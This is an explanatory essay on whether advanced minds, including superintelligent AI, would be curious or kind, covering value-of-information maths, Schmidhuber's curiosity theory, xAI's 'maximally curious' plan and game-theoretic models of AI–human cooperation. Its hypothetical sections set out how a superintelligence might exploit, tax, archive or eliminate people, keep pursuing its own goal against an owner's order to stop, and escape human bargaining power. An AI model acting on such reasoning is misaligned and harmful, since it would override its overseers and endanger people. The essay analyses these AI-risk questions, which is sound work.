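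In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) imagines that explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon. Scientists discover that it is simulating a world with an agent inside, and engineers work out how to place an object in that world and control it. This lets them interact with the agent much as a diver interacts with an octopus. After enough time, they might call the agent conscious, or they might not. If its behavior remained completely unintelligible, Shanahan thinks that the word "conscious" would not apply and that people would not be missing a hidden fact.

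The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober are more willing to suppose that very different beings are conscious. According to Nautilus' *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, they start from the Copernican principle that our place in the universe is probably not special. It would then be surprising if flesh-and-blood creatures on Earth were the only conscious beings. This is a reason to expect conscious aliens somewhere, though it doesn't help us recognise one.

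Shanahan admits that his diagram is philosophically problematic and says its purpose is "purely rhetorical". The diagram is also about consciousness, not ability. He notes that complexity would need a third scale, on which an inscrutable being might be far from the brick. People could see that such a being had dammed a river, and prepare for the flood, with no idea what it was like to be that being.

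### When refusing likeness is the mistake

Some people who study animals think the fear of anthropomorphism has also done harm. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. He agreed that careless anthropomorphism was a mistake but warned, as quoted in Pocket, that the actions of great apes sometimes "make little sense if we refuse to assume intentions and feelings". When two chimpanzees embrace after a fight, it is simpler to say that they are making up than to invent a separate explanation for each gesture.

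De Waal was right that denying a trait requires evidence, just as attributing one does. The three-step argument does not show that an alien would have no feelings. But de Waal's case for attributing human traits to apes depends on their close relationship to humans, which an alien or a program written from scratch would not have. Without that relationship, similar behaviour could have different causes, as Kasparov and Deep Blue could arrive at the same move by quite different processes.

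One can also talk about what a machine believes and wants without taking a view on what it feels. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and defined it, in a passage Shanahan quotes, as "interpreting the behavior of an entity ... as if it were a rational agent". You work out what the thing ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act accordingly.

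Kasparov used something like this stance to win the 1996 match. He worked out Deep Blue's priorities, such as winning material and attacking the king, then steered the later games into positions that gave it nothing definite to aim for, where he found it played without a plan. This worked because he had identified the machine's own aims. He would have predicted its play less well if he had expected it to become tired or overconfident, as a human opponent might.

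Shanahan thinks anthropomorphic language causes trouble when it creates false expectations. People who say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold don't expect to discuss the weather with it. But someone who says ChatGPT "thinks" a certain player won Wimbledon will expect to be able to discuss tennis with it, and they can. It is much harder to tell which other expectations are safe with a language model than with a thermostat.

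### Whether the fear of superintelligence is a projection

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that people who fear superintelligence are themselves anthropomorphising. He says they take traits they vaguely perceive in themselves, such as intention and general intelligence, and imagine "super" versions of them in machines. In his view, they treat a program that looks further ahead than humans in the game of Go as a step towards a superintelligence with its own intentions. Rao replies that a printed bus timetable would, by that standard, be thinking a thousand moves ahead.

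Rao argues that special fears about AI make sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, as there presumably is for a bat, and if the machine's experience goes beyond ours in some way. He thought GPT-3, then a leading language model, did not meet the first condition because text from the internet does not amount to an experience of a world. He allowed that a robot with a body might meet it.

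Some popular fears do fit Rao's description. One of his readers compared imagined superintelligences to film monsters, which have a magnified human ability to pursue goals but no human empathy. But an AI doesn't need experiences to be dangerous, just as Deep Blue didn't need them to beat Kasparov.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also explains what is wrong with the timetable. The timetable lists a thousand stops but cannot find another route when a road is closed, so it would achieve very little in most environments. Likewise, the argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to survive does not require the agent to fear death as humans do.

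### Whether the argument condemns our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson objects that this kind of reasoning, as used in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would also count against our own descendants. By his account, they argue that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. They also argue, he says, that happy minds are rare, so the minds that replaced us would probably have little of value in their lives.

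Hanson says the same reasoning applies to future people. Genes and culture will change them in ways we can't predict, and those who change will eventually be far more powerful than those who don't. If this is a reason to prevent advanced AI, it is also a reason to prevent any descendants who differ much from us, so Hanson thinks the argument must prove too much. He also doubts that happiness is rare, that we can learn nothing from past selection about what later minds will want, and that people could influence such minds only at the beginning.

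One of the book's authors replied on Overcoming Bias with a comparison to car engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to a good design will ruin it, but an engineer who understands the design can still improve it. In the same way, people who value fun could deliberately produce descendants who value it too. Hanson asked whether such informed changes were really easier to make in human descendants than in AI.

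Another answer is that our descendants will inherit human brains and change from there, which gives us a reason to expect human traits in them that we lack for an alien. That reason weakens with time. If a trait had a 0.5 per cent chance of disappearing in each generation, and nothing favoured keeping it, it would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. Useful traits can last much longer. Another commenter gave the example of the vertebrate heart, which has evolved into many forms over about 500 million years and still pumps blood in all of them.

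Hanson is therefore right that the argument extends to our remote descendants, but in its modest form this is not absurd. People and plants have a common ancestor, yet we don't expect plants to have human mental traits such as a sense of humour. His objection is more effective against the stronger claim that minds very different from ours would almost certainly have no joy in their lives. To support that claim, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to know what kinds of minds selection and training tend to produce, and how common joy is among them.

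## Curiosity: a drive or a calculation

Curiosity is perhaps the human trait most likely to be shared by all advanced minds, but the word covers three things that usually go together in people: investigating the unknown, enjoying the investigation, and valuing knowledge for its own sake. Each can occur without the others. A tax inspector may go through a company's accounts carefully, take no pleasure in it, and forget them once the case is over. A raccoon that pries at a sealed container is investigating, and may be enjoying itself, but it presumably doesn't value knowledge for its own sake.

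Any advanced mind would have to investigate the world, because it can't steer events without predicting them, and it can't predict much about a world it has never examined. It also can't always tell in advance which facts will matter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this on If Anyone Builds It, and think it is probably why animals evolved curiosity, since an animal that took no delight in learning would have missed facts that later proved vital.

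They deny that an advanced mind must therefore love finding things out. That conclusion assumes that a mind without curiosity would never investigate anything, but it could have other reasons to investigate. Suppose you notice a discoloured patch of ground. Curiosity might move you to dig for no particular reason, and you might find buried treasure. A mind without curiosity could find the same treasure by studying past cases in which idle digging had turned up something useful, then adopting a policy for when to investigate. It might always look into strange squawking from the bathroom, never check whether its hand was still attached to its wrist, and dig up discoloured ground only when digging took little effort.

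Human curiosity evolved long before anyone studied physics, and it is not especially good at picking out useful knowledge. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning. The mathematical explanation is far more useful, but it often bores the students who learn it.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theory has a measure for the useful part of curiosity. The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it acts:

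VOI = E[max_a u(a, x)] − max_a E[u(a, x)]

Here x is the unknown fact, u(a, x) is the payoff from action a if the fact is x, and E is the average over the possible values of x, weighted by probability. In the first term the agent learns x before picking the best action, while in the second it has to pick one action without knowing x.

Suppose a safe act pays 10, while a risky one pays 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The risky act is worth only 5 on average, so an agent that knows no more than this will play safe and get 10. If it could find out beforehand whether the risky act would pay, it would take the 100 when it was there and the safe 10 when it was not:

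0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5

The answer is therefore worth 4.5, and the agent should investigate if it would give up less than that by doing so. In 19 cases out of 20 it will learn that the risky act would have gained it nothing. Someone watching it check one unlikely possibility after another might think it was fascinated by them.

A less reliable test is worth less. If the test is right 80 per cent of the time, an encouraging result raises the chance of a payoff from 5 to about 17 per cent. That is still enough to justify the risk, but the agent's expected payoff with the test falls to 11.7, so the test is worth only 1.7. If the highest possible payoff from the risky act were 9, even a perfect test would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose the safe act whatever the result.

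This last case shows how to tell the two kinds of interest in knowledge apart. An agent that values knowledge only for its usefulness will spend nothing on an answer that can't affect what it does, but many people spend money on such answers, for instance by buying books about the first second of the universe.

An AI that already made these calculations well would have little reason to give itself the pleasure of curiosity, since it would judge the change by its existing goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a drug that makes you delight in opening car doors. People open car doors to get in and out of cars, so the drug would not make you better at buying groceries, and it might make you worse if you stayed in the car park opening and closing the door.

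They think a superintelligence would most likely use an explicit calculation to serve the purpose of curiosity, though they aren't certain. They are more confident that an AI would not have the human version, which they consider one peculiar method among many.

### When to stop exploring

Boredom seems useful for a similar reason. A mind that never tired of repetition might keep doing the same thing and miss something better. But an agent can also calculate when to try new things by weighing exploration against exploitation (using the best option found so far).

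Imagine an agent with N pulls to spend on a huge row of levers. Each lever has a fixed payoff somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and one pull reveals it. The agent decides in advance to try k levers and then to keep pulling the best of them. A new lever pays 1/2 on average, and the best of k levers pays k/(k + 1) on average, so the expected total is

T(k) = k/2 + (N − k) · k/(k + 1)

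This is largest when k is about √(2(N + 1)) − 1.

| Pulls available | Levers to try | Share spent exploring | Average payoff per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 0.873 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 0.986 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% | 0.999 |

With more time, the agent tries more levers but spends a smaller share of its time trying new ones. An agent that loved novelty and tried a new lever every time would average only 0.5. An agent that could change its plan along the way would do slightly better than the table shows, because it could stop exploring early if it found a very good lever. It would still spend most of a long life pulling the same lever.

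Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to an AI that controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it has to experiment. It might spend a million years using up one galaxy on experiments, never making the same cheesecake twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it had found. It would know that a human would find this unbearably dull, but it wouldn't care. It would also have explored every promising kind of technology while it still had something to gain.

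The example depends on the best cheesecake staying the best. If someone reset all the levers after every 100 pulls, the agent should try about 13 new ones in each hundred pulls for as long as it lived. Animals also live in a changing world, where food runs out and rivals learn, which may be one reason their interest in new things lasts. But the agent still explores only for the payoff, and would stop if the levers stopped changing. A love of novelty lasts only if variety is part of what the agent wants. An AI that wanted to eat as many *different* cheesecakes as possible, for example, would never settle on one.

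People still readily expect machines to get bored. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a self-driving car should perhaps not be too intelligent, because it might get bored. "You don't put Einstein in a car," he said. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replied that the car is not going to get bored. Einstein would suffer as a chauffeur because he wanted to do other things, but a car that wanted only to drive safely would have no such reason to suffer, however intelligent it was.

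### Why a limited mind might need a drive

Calculating the value of an answer is itself demanding, because an agent has to consider everything it might learn and everything it might then do. It also has to consider questions in groups, since one answer may be worth very little without another, as with the two halves of a safe's combination. Twenty questions form more than a million groups. The agent could first ask whether the calculation was worth doing, but that would take another calculation. A superintelligence could calculate far more than a person can, but its decisions would probably be more complicated too.

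A mind with limited time might therefore do better with a standing tendency to look at whatever it is likely to learn from. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a theory of such a drive that he had been developing for two decades. The ideal version of this drive still takes a lot of computation, and his overview begins with methods that are "theoretically optimal (but not necessarily practical)".

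Schmidhuber's agent has two parts, which he set out in a 2010 lecture, *Formal Theory of Fun & Creativity*. One part learns to predict or compress the record of everything the agent has observed. The other chooses what to do, and gets a reward whenever the first part improves. If L is the number of bits the agent needs to store its history h, the reward for an improvement is

r = L_before(h) − L_after(h)

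Suppose the agent sees 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Until it spots the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. Afterwards it might need only 20, so it earns a reward of 980. Another 1,000 digits of the same pattern earn it almost nothing, because it can already predict them. A record of 1,000 coin tosses earns it nothing, since storing the record takes about 1,000 bits however long the agent studies it. The agent will therefore leave both the familiar pattern and the coin tosses, and look for something it does not yet know but can learn.

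Schmidhuber uses "beauty" for how far an observer can compress something and "interestingness" for how fast the compression is improving. He therefore writes in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) that "known beauty is boring" unless it brings some other reward. The drive is most useful when external rewards are rare or absent, as in a large maze with a single prize at the end. According to *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), it keeps an agent exploring even then.

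A small change to the reward can ruin the drive. Some designs reward an agent when its predictions fail, and random noise never becomes predictable. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let an agent change the channel at random. The agent learned to find its way through the maze far more slowly because it could never predict the next channel. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Rewarding learning progress avoids it in principle, since an agent can't get better at predicting pure noise. In practice, an agent can't always tell noise from a complicated pattern it hasn't learned yet, so it may give up too early or persist too long.

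Evolution also seems to have produced a drive and not just a calculation. *A Formal Theory of Creativity to Model the Creation of Art* notes that psychologists in the 1950s, including Daniel Berlyne and Harry Harlow, came to see curiosity as a motive for exploring that did not depend on needs such as hunger. Harlow's monkeys repeatedly took mechanical puzzles apart without a food reward. This is good evidence that a drive suits minds with small brains and short lives. It is weaker evidence about a mind with enormous computing power, and no evidence about whether such a mind would enjoy itself. Schmidhuber calls his agent's reward "fun", but in the program it is a number that changes what the agent does next.

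His agent comes close to valuing knowledge for its own sake, since it will pursue learning that brings it no other benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that something like this could happen by accident. An AI rewarded for exploring early in its training might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They doubt these would look much like human curiosity, and suggest the AI might later replace them with a more efficient calculation.

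But a mind that had come to want discoveries for their own sake would see making fewer discoveries as a loss, just as the cube-maker sees making fewer cubes as a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against *acquiring* curiosity therefore also gives such a mind a reason to keep it. They grant that the pressure for efficiency applies only to an AI that doesn't already prefer the emotional way of doing things. So although all advanced minds investigate, some might love knowledge and others might not, depending on how they arose.

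### A maximally curious AI

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he proposed making AI safe by making it as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He said an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". In a remark collected by Quotewise, he says of truth, curiosity and beauty, "If AI cares about those three things, it will care ..."

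Musk preferred this to programming an AI with morality, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about the Waluigi effect, named after the wicked counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. The idea is that an AI that has learned exactly what is good has also learned exactly what is bad, and might flip from one to the other.

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander replied that he felt deep affection for the plan, but that it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. He observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely benefit. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally made colonies of happy rats to see what would happen,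 and once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Alexander also doubted that anyone could train an AI to have the right kind of curiosity. Suppose xAI rewarded an AI whenever it seemed curious, and the AI uncovered Mayan cities in Guatemala and sent probes to Neptune's moons. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be more curious about things the more complex they are. Random noise is more complex than people by some definitions, so the AI might replace people with noise.

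The worry about noise applies to an AI that seeks complexity or surprise, but not to one that seeks learning progress in Schmidhuber's sense. The problem with the latter is that it would lose interest in people once it stopped learning from them. Alexander's other examples apply to both kinds of AI. He saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect, but pointed out that if it were real, a maximally curious AI could flip into one that preferred boring moon rocks to interesting cities.

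Human curiosity would be hard to copy in any case, because people are curious about some truths and not others. *Maximal curiousity is not useful* gives the example of a child who loves dinosaurs but hates history homework. Most people care more about what Arthur told Bob about Charlie than about the number of valence electrons in carbon, although the fact about carbon is far more important. These preferences come from human values, so giving an AI human curiosity would require specifying much of what people value. According to the essay, even success might not help, because people find conflict more interesting than harmony, if fiction is any guide.

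Alexander's most practical objection is that an AI whose own goal is to satisfy its curiosity may not stop if that goal turns out to be a mistake. If the AI follows orders instead, its owner can order it to be curious, and then order it to stop if it starts dissecting people.

### Protect, preserve or experiment

Musk still defended the idea in 2026. When Patel objected that people are trying to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees expand their range, Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had made protected zones for them instead.

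Interest in chimpanzees has led people to protect some in reserves, but also to keep the skeletons of others in museums and to experiment on living ones. For decades, laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis to study the disease, choosing them because their similarity to people made the results more informative. Reserves also owe a good deal to people who care what happens to chimpanzees, and curiosity alone would not supply that concern.

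As Musk claims, a curious AI has most reason to protect people if it wants to learn something that only free, living people can show it, such as where civilisation will go if left alone. That gives the AI a reason not to interfere, because an experiment would spoil the observation. But an AI that refused to interfere would not cure anyone's diseases either. Mowshowitz adds that where humanity will go is easiest to work out if the answer is "nowhere". A curious AI might therefore simplify the world if it wanted its questions answered, but leave it complicated if it wanted an endless supply of questions.

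Keeping a specimen or a record of something takes fewer resources than protecting the living thing. In 1844 hunters killed the last known breeding pair of great auks for a dealer who wanted specimens, and the birds' rarity had made them more desirable. A superintelligence could do something similar but keep far better records. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* imagines one that keeps human brains in amber, or stores a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. If it could learn all it wanted from the file, it would not need the people. Alexander expects a curious superintelligence to scan everyone and then run simulations, because living people would be inconvenient.

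Whether the AI would keep needing living people depends on how quickly it learned from them. Suppose watching humanity taught it 100 units of knowledge in the first year and half as much in each year after that. If it could learn 1 unit a year by using the Earth for something else, it would switch in the eighth year, when watching humanity would teach it only about 0.8 units. Musk could reply that people keep changing. If they produced 5 units of new knowledge every year, the AI would never switch to a use that yielded 1 unit a year, but it would still eventually switch to one that yielded 6.

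People therefore have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the same matter and energy, not just more interesting than the rocks on Mars, the comparison Musk keeps making. When Patel pressed him on this, Musk answered that getting rid of humanity would make room for only a few more robots, all identical, and that the AI would lose everything it could have learned from people. This is a reasonable argument against replacing people with copies of one machine, but as Patel said, the AI could make a million different varieties of robot.

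Patel then conceded that a curious AI might keep people too. In a large enough universe, it could build its robots and still leave the Earth alone, since the millionth variety of robot would probably teach it less than the only human civilisation. This is perhaps the best argument for Musk's proposal, but it supports keeping only some people, not eight billion, and it doesn't settle how they would live. Fortune (2023) drew a comparison with "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 story in which a supercomputer wipes out humanity except for five people, whom it tortures for entertainment or revenge.

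### What Musk and xAI say now

xAI has put more weight on truth than on curiosity. SpaceX, which acquired the company in early 2026, calls xAI's model Grok "truth-seeking" in its prospectus, according to ChainCatcher. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, the company's mission is "to understand the universe through maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". To keep its models under control, xAI relies on human and automated oversight, training against deception and flattery, and tests of AI agents in closed environments. Other AI developers use much the same methods, and none of them requires the model to find people interesting.

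Truth-seeking has been hard to instil as well. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* recounts that after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. The incident shows that an instruction to follow the evidence can have effects quite different from those intended, but not what a superintelligence that cared about truth would do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a mind to be lethal too, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

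Skill at finding truths does not make a mind good either. Patel reminded Musk that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had made real discoveries. Musk replied that they were stuck in a system and did their physics within it. But in saying so, he concedes that a mind can be rigorous about physics while serving almost any purpose.

Musk no longer expects people to control a superintelligence, so much depends on what it wants. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that truth-seeking and curiosity were still the most important principles for making AI safe. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects a curious AI to value human civilisation as a sample of evolution, and to watch people from a distance as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve.

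In an interview released on 1 December, which Huxiu also translated, he suggested that an AI could instead aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Such an AI would have a reason to protect people even if it found them dull, though it might let some of them lose their freedom if others gained more.

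## Friendliness: whether advanced minds would be kind

A curious mind might study people closely without caring what happened to them. But according to Live Science's *Study: If We're Not Alone, We Should Fear the Aliens*, the psychologist Albert Harrison cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans thought aliens were more likely to be friendly than hostile.

"Friendly" can mean several things, which often go together in people but need not go together in other minds. Suppose a shopkeeper always gives children the right change.

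| Disposition | Why the shopkeeper is honest | When the honesty might end |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating because it pays | Cheating would drive customers away | Nobody would find out |
| Keeping promises | A sign in the window promises fair dealing | The promise doesn't cover the case |
| Feeling empathy | A child's distress is upsetting to see | The child is out of sight |
| Caring about others for their own sake | The shopkeeper wants the children to do well | Something else matters more |

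We can't tell from a year of honest sales whether the shopkeeper cares about the children if cheating would have been bad for business every time. We would learn more from what the shopkeeper did when cheating was safe. Someone can also understand what others feel without being kind, like the torturer in the earlier example.

### Why old civilisations might be peaceful

One argument that advanced minds would be kind is that any old civilisation must have survived its own weapons. A civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each century would have a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴, of lasting a million years. A civilisation that old has almost certainly made its self-destruction much less likely.

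A civilisation might have achieved peace at home through cooperation, one faction's victory over all the others, or constant surveillance. That peace is weak evidence of how it treats outsiders. The ants in a colony work together closely, but in many species they kill ants from neighbouring colonies.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom 2026; first appeared in 2024) gives a more general reason to expect cooperation. A hunter with more meat than she can eat loses little by sharing it, and may later survive a run of bad luck because others share with her. Such runs can be long. Hadza hunters of large game in Tanzania succeeded on average once in 37 days of hunting during the wet season.

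Vallstrom argues that cooperation becomes easier as wealth grows, because the benefit of resources often grows only logarithmically. If a civilisation measured its benefit by the base-10 logarithm of the number of stars it held, going from 10 billion stars to 100 billion would add no more than going from one star to ten. It would have little reason to fight for those stars or even to settle them, which might explain why we have detected no other civilisations. Vallstrom expects the same of superintelligent AIs that are subject to evolution in a broad sense. Vallstrom also doubts that nuclear war is the explanation, since avoiding war is a cooperation problem and evolution tends to favour solutions to such problems.

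How quickly the benefits diminish depends on what a mind wants. For the AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible, the last star is worth as much as the first. The evidence from humans is mixed. Vallstrom points to homicide rates, which have fallen over the centuries, but also reports experiments in which one person decides how to divide money with another, and offers a smaller share as the sum grows.

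Even if Vallstrom is right, a superintelligent AI might not be very kind. Vallstrom expects it would help if another such AI or an old society asked and helping required little sacrifice. It would probably not intervene in everything, and Vallstrom suggests we wouldn't blame it for failing to help the dinosaurs or the Neanderthals.

*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that a superintelligence would see that cooperation is the only rational choice, because defection succeeds only when an agent can't foresee all the consequences. It calls cooperation an attractor, a state towards which complex systems tend to move. Drawing on the biologist Michael Levin, it compares an AI that pursues one goal at everyone else's expense to a cancer cell, which has stopped working with the rest of the body. The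 essay accepts that this view would need reconsidering if experiments showed that more intelligent artificial systems cheat one another more.

But the cells of a body share nearly all their genes, and they usually die if the body does. People and a superintelligence might have no such common fate. Cooperation inside one body can also harm another, as when a tiger's cells work together to catch a deer. A mind that foresaw every consequence of betraying someone would refrain only if some of those consequences were bad by its own standards.

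### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study cooperation between selfish agents with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or cheat, without knowing what the other will do. Your payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You cheat | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, you do better by cheating whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each have got by cooperating.

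Repetition can change this. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. If both keep cooperating, each can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player who cheats now gets 5 in this round and 1 in each later round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

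which simplifies to

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

If the chance of another round is 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 30 on average and cheating 14. If the chance is 20 per cent, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton applied this game to biology in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981). Using a mathematical model and a computer tournament, they found that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started among agents that do not cooperate, do well against many other strategies, and resist invasion once established. They meant the theory to cover bacteria as well as primates. Bacteria presumably have no sympathy for one another, so this kind of cooperation can evolve without sympathy.

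Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other always to cheat, neither can gain by being the first to cooperate. Permanent retaliation is also fragile, because a single accidental cheat ends cooperation for good. If each player cheats by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, the chance that both get through 50 rounds without an accident is 37 per cent. More forgiving strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, can recover from some mistakes.

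### When one side is too weak to retaliate

The calculation assumes that a player who cheats will do worse in later rounds. If one player is so strong that it can expect a payoff of p instead of 1 in every round after it cheats, it has a selfish reason to cooperate only if w ≥ 2/(5 − p).

| Stronger player's payoff per round after cheating | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
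| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

People facing a superintelligence could be in the last row. If it could take whatever it wanted, it would lose nothing if they stopped cooperating. It could also kill them, and then there would be no later rounds.

Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a selfish superintelligence might limit what it takes from people. If people could move to a rival AI's territory, each AI would have to take less or lose its producers. Even without rivals, a patient AI would gain more by taxing people than by ruining them. For example, suppose people produce 100 units a year as long as the AI takes no more than 40, and stop producing if it takes everything. Taking everything yields 100 units once, while taking 40 a year yields 120 over three years.

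Thompson's last case is an AI with no long-term stake in humanity. It can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so people could threaten to produce only what they need to survive unless it paid them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and it cares little about the future. But people do worse in each successive case, and Thompson compares the AI that taxes them to a rational autocrat.

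A common reply is that the strong don't trade with the weak, just as people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the obstacle to trading with ants is that we can't communicate with them. Ants could do many useful jobs for us if we could explain what we wanted and what we would give in return. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. Grace thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing to offer and we could simply take it if they did, is broadly wrong, but accepts that people might eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us.

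Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when that would matter. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without people, and x the share of all resources that it leaves to them. An AI that doesn't care about people gains from the arrangement only if

1 − x > θ

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, people could then be as well off as they were before AI with a tenth of the resources. If that tenth is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going, the AI keeps 90 per cent of its full output. It gains from leaving people that share if it could produce only 80 per cent without them, but not if it could produce 95 per cent. People's ability to do damage can also protect them, but an AI that didn't need them at all would leave them that share only if it expected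 to lose more than a tenth of its output in a conflict.

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less and any damage people can do will matter less to it. The first assumption could fail, because new kinds of work might keep people useful. If both hold, people will eventually have no bargaining power, and will stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Thompson's optimism and Mohseni's pessimism are compatible, because Thompson describes what a selfish AI might do while people have something it wants, and Mohseni describes what happens when they no longer do.

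### Whether a promise would help

People might try to reach an agreement with an AI before it became too strong. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI with broadly human abilities and argues that such agreements would be hard to make. Each side might misjudge the other's strength, and neither could easily bind itself to keep its word.

To see why a change in power matters, suppose two sides dispute 100 units of land, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both prefer to split the land equally. But if one side will soon be strong enough to win nine times out of ten, it will then expect 80 from a war and have no reason to accept less, leaving the other side with at most 20. Unless the other side trusts its rival's promise to keep to an equal split, it may prefer to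 fight now, even though both would be better off if that promise were kept.

An AI that valued keeping its word for its own sake could solve this problem, if people could tell that it had this value. It would still be less kind than an AI that cared about them, because it might keep every promise and do nothing about a danger nobody had thought to mention.

### Stronger watchers, reputation and cheap kindness

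Even an AI with nothing to fear from people might spare them because a stronger civilisation could be watching how it treated weaker minds. Suppose the AI expects to control 100 billion stars and would have to give up one of them to spare the Solar System. If the watcher would take everything from an AI that destroyed people, sparing them would be worthwhile as long as the chance of such a watcher was above one in 100 billion.

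But other watchers are just as easy to imagine. One might punish an AI for leaving a star unused, or for protecting a species that could become a rival. The argument works only if the AI has reason to think watchers who protect the weak are more likely than watchers who want the opposite. Sparing the Earth may also require the AI to give up much more at the beginning, when it has no other planet from which to expand.

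Even without a hidden watcher, an AI that wanted to trade with other powerful minds might treat people well to show that it didn't exploit weaker partners. This would work if the other minds saw people as partners like themselves. But a company that poisons the rats in its warehouse doesn't usually lose customers over it, because they don't see themselves as being like the rats. Other powerful minds might likewise see people as too different from themselves for the AI's treatment of people to affect its reputation.

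Kindness might also require an AI to give up very little. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave people their share and still collect almost all of it. A mind that cared about people even slightly might think this worth doing, but one that didn't care at all would have no reason to do it.

Caring slightly about people may not be enough either. In Mohseni's model, the AI adds up the values it places on its own output and on human welfare. As it becomes more capable, it can do more with the same resources, so it gives up more by leaving them to people. If its goals are insatiable, it must care about people more and more for them to stay as well off as they were before AI. An AI whose own goals had diminishing returns could be more generous, since additional resources would eventually be of little use to it.

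### Whether sympathy is a human peculiarity

Soares doubts that minds in general would care even slightly in the right way. He would be happy with a future full of strange minds that enjoyed themselves in ways he couldn't understand. But he regards this broad sympathy as a human value, which other minds need not share. He imagines people meeting the drones of a spacefaring ant queen. The drones say they would like to kill the people and take their resources, but will trade because the people are too powerful. When the people ask whether all sentient beings come to respect one another, the drones reply that this is just something people do.

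The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that humans care a little about what much weaker creatures want, even when they gain nothing by it. Humans are the only minds of this kind we have observed, so he sees no good reason to think such kindness is extremely rare. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

Soares replied that people might help a weaker species in ways it would not have chosen. For example, he would rather help fish develop into beings that could understand friendship than give them whatever they wanted. Christiano answered that most people would notice if the creatures hated the help and would try something else. Another participant pointed out that people who weren't sure how to help could leave the creatures alone.

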